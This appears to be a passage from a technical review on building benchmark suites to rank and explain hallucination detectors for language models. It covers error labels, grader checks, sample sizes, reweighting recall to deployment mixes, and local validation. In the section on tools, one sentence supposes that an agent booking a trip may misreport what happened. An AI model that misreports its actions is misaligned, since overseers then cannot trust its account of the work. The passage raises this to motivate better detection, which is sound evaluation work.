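A suite that could both rank detectors and explain the ranking would combine parts of existing benchmarks. It would mainly supply prompts and source documents, so that each new model could write its own answers. It would also keep answers from older models, so that detectors could be compared on identical text.

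| Component | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Answers written by the model under test | Keeps the model's real errors and avoids the style of invented ones |
| Labels for the type of error | Shows what each detector misses and allows reweighting |
| Matched sets that vary length, language or passage | Separates causes that differ together in ordinary datasets |
| Text-only, question-only and length baselines | Measures how far clues alone can go |
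| Graders checked by people on every dataset | Reveals errors that favour some detectors |
| Subject areas and formats kept out of training | Tests trained detectors without labels from the target |
| Confidence intervals for differences between detectors | Prevents tiny leads from deciding the order |

For the matched sets, experimenters could ask the same 500 questions in every combination of short or long answer, English or another language, and with or without a passage. These eight conditions would give 4,000 answers per model. Comparing detectors across two conditions that differ in one respect would show which ones do relatively better when that respect changes.

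The model will also make different mistakes in each condition, so part of any effect will come from the mistakes rather than from answer length. To separate the two, the experimenters could rewrite the same answer at several lengths without changing its claims. These rewrites should only supplement the natural answers, because detectors that use token probabilities may treat rewritten text differently.

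Error labels should at least distinguish confabulations, consistent errors, contradictions of a passage and unsupported additions. These categories overlap, since a model can repeat a contradiction in every sample. Each answer therefore needs one label for whether the model repeats it across samples and another for how it relates to the evidence.

A benchmark suite would need to test its grader separately on each dataset. Mittal and Mittal labelled TruthfulQA answers by their word overlap with the multiple-choice options. Their four detectors scored 0.46 to 0.59, compared with 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA. Mittal and Mittal blame the labels, which marked about 60% of the answers correct, although models of this size usually get less than 30% right. They may be right, but consistent errors by the model would also pull these detectors' scores towards 0.5. A person could have distinguished between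 these explanations by grading about 100 answers. If people check 200 answers that the grader marked correct and agree on 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about ±4 percentage points.

Measuring detector performance precisely for each error type takes many answers. If two detectors have AUROCs near 0.75 and their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, measuring the gap between their AUROCs to within ±0.03 takes about 520 hallucinations and 520 correct answers. For three equally common error types, the suite would need 1,560 hallucinations, or 15,600 answers from a model that is wrong 10% of the time. Its builders can reduce the total number of answers by oversampling difficult questions, as long as they publish the sampling rates so that users can correct for the oversampling.

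### Reweighting the results to a deployment

With results for each error type, a developer can estimate performance on a different mix. The mixture rule does this for AUROC, and the same reasoning applies to recall at a fixed threshold. If type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the deployment's hallucinations and the detector catches a share $r_k$ of that type, then

$$\text{recall} = \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

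In this invented example, both detectors have a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Type of error | Recall, sampling detector | Recall, probe | Share in the suite | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed fact | 0.80 | 0.60 | 60% | 20% |
| Repeated misconception | 0.10 | 0.45 | 20% | 10% |
| Claim missing from the passage | 0.30 | 0.50 | 20% | 70% |
| All errors, suite's mix | 0.56 | 0.55 | | |
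| All errors, deployment's mix | 0.38 | 0.52 | | |

The sampling detector narrowly wins on the suite, but it would score about 0.14 lower than the probe in deployment. The developer doesn't need to know the exact mix of errors, because if misconceptions stay at 10%, the probe remains better until guessed facts exceed 54%.

A biased sample of errors can still distort the estimate. If the developer already runs the sampling detector and studies only the errors it has flagged, guessed facts would make up 42% of the sample instead of 20%, and the probe's estimated lead would shrink from 0.14 to 0.04. The developer should estimate the mix from randomly chosen answers, including unflagged ones.

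Reweighting fails if a detector's recall on a given error type differs between the suite and the deployment. A detector that catches half of the unsupported claims about a one-page passage may catch far fewer about a 90-page contract. Correct answers can also differ between the suite and the deployment. If a chatbot asks many follow-up questions and the detector flags them as unsupported claims, the false alarm rate will rise above 5% whatever the mix of errors.

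Reweighting cannot estimate a detector's recall on error types that the suite lacks. If those types make up 20% of a deployment's errors, the detector could catch all or none of them, so its overall recall is uncertain by 20 percentage points. Categories with few examples also leave recall uncertain. Chen and colleagues found that most detectors caught contradictions and unmentioned claims at statistically similar rates, but their percentages imply that the test included only 27 hallucinations of the unmentioned kind. A sample that small could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points.

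### Long answers, search and tools

Whole-answer labels become less useful as answers get longer. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, 14% of three-sentence answers and 64% of twenty-sentence answers will contain an unsupported sentence. A detector could then get a good AUROC by counting sentences. For long answers, a suite should label individual claims, as *HALoGEN* does, and report whether the detector finds the incorrect claims. Users may also want to know how serious each error is, which a count of claims doesn't capture.

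For systems that search the web, the suite would need a saved copy of every page they retrieved. Without these copies, a later grader may see different evidence and be unable to tell whether the system misread the page or repeated an error from it. The suite would also need separate labels for whether an answer is true and whether the retrieved pages support it, because a page may be outdated.

For models that write out their reasoning, the suite should test detectors with and without access to that reasoning, since a provider may hide some or all of it. The suite should also record whether an error in the reasoning reached the final answer.

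When a model uses tools, it can err by taking a wrong action. In OpenHalDet's one tool-use dataset, the model has to produce calls to software functions. With Llama-3.1-8B, self-evaluation scores 0.88 on TriviaQA but only 0.63 on this dataset, while SAPLMA scores 0.92 and 0.93. But a call is only one step in a task. An agent that books a trip may make dozens of calls and misreport what happened, so a suite needs complete task records, with labels for both the first wrong step and the outcome.

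Many developers use models through an interface that exposes no activations. In OpenHalDet, the four detectors with the best overall averages for Llama-3.1-8B all need activations. The best average falls from 0.78 to 0.73 without activations, and to 0.72 without token probabilities as well. A suite should rank detectors separately for each level of access and include probes that run on a second, open model.

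Detectors can also fail to run. Chen and colleagues tested ReDeEP, which stores a model's full attention weights. On TRIVIA+, between 14% and 22% of the responses needed more memory than a 95-gigabyte graphics processor had. Chen and colleagues kept these responses in the results with a neutral score of 0.5, which is fairer than dropping them. A suite should also report the share of failures, because a developer may need a backup detector for those answers.

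### One broad suite or local validation

Mittal and Mittal advise developers to recheck any detector on the exact model they plan to deploy. This is sensible given how much rankings vary, but a small local test can leave a detector's performance very uncertain. In their own experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, only 12 of 200 answers were correct, and the 95% interval for semantic entropy's AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.86.

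A developer whose model is usually right has few hallucinations to test detectors on. If 100 graded answers include 10 hallucinations, an AUROC of 0.75 has a confidence interval of about ±0.18. With 1,000 answers and 100 hallucinations, the interval narrows to about ±0.06. Choosing the best of 16 detectors from the smaller sample would mostly depend on luck. A developer with a new product may have no real answers to grade.

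A broad suite can supply many more errors, including rare ones, and let many users share the same carefully graded answers. It also gives researchers a common test. But it can't represent every company's documents, users and instructions, and developers may tune detectors to it once it is public. Keeping some domains private and replacing them regularly would reduce that risk.

The two work best in sequence. The suite can narrow 16 candidates to two or three that suit the available access, budget and likely errors, and local answers can decide among them. The developer can also combine the two sources of evidence numerically. Let $g_S$ be the gap between two detectors that the suite predicts and $g_L$ the gap in the local sample, with standard error $\sigma$. If the suite's predictions typically miss the true gap by $\tau$, with no consistent bias, a reasonable estimate is

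$$g = \lambda g_L + (1-\lambda)g_S, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose detector A leads detector B by 0.05 on the suite, B leads by 0.04 on the local sample, and $\tau$ is 0.08. If the local standard error is 0.12, the local result gets 31% of the weight and A leads by 0.02 in the combined estimate. If the standard error is 0.04, the local result gets 80% of the weight and B leads by 0.02.

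Estimating $\tau$ requires a study that compares suites with real deployments. Until someone runs one, developers have to guess how far to trust a suite, and the safest guess is a large $\tau$, which gives more weight to local answers. They should also repeat the local test after changing the model, its instructions or its sources, because any of these changes can alter the errors and the order of the detectors.
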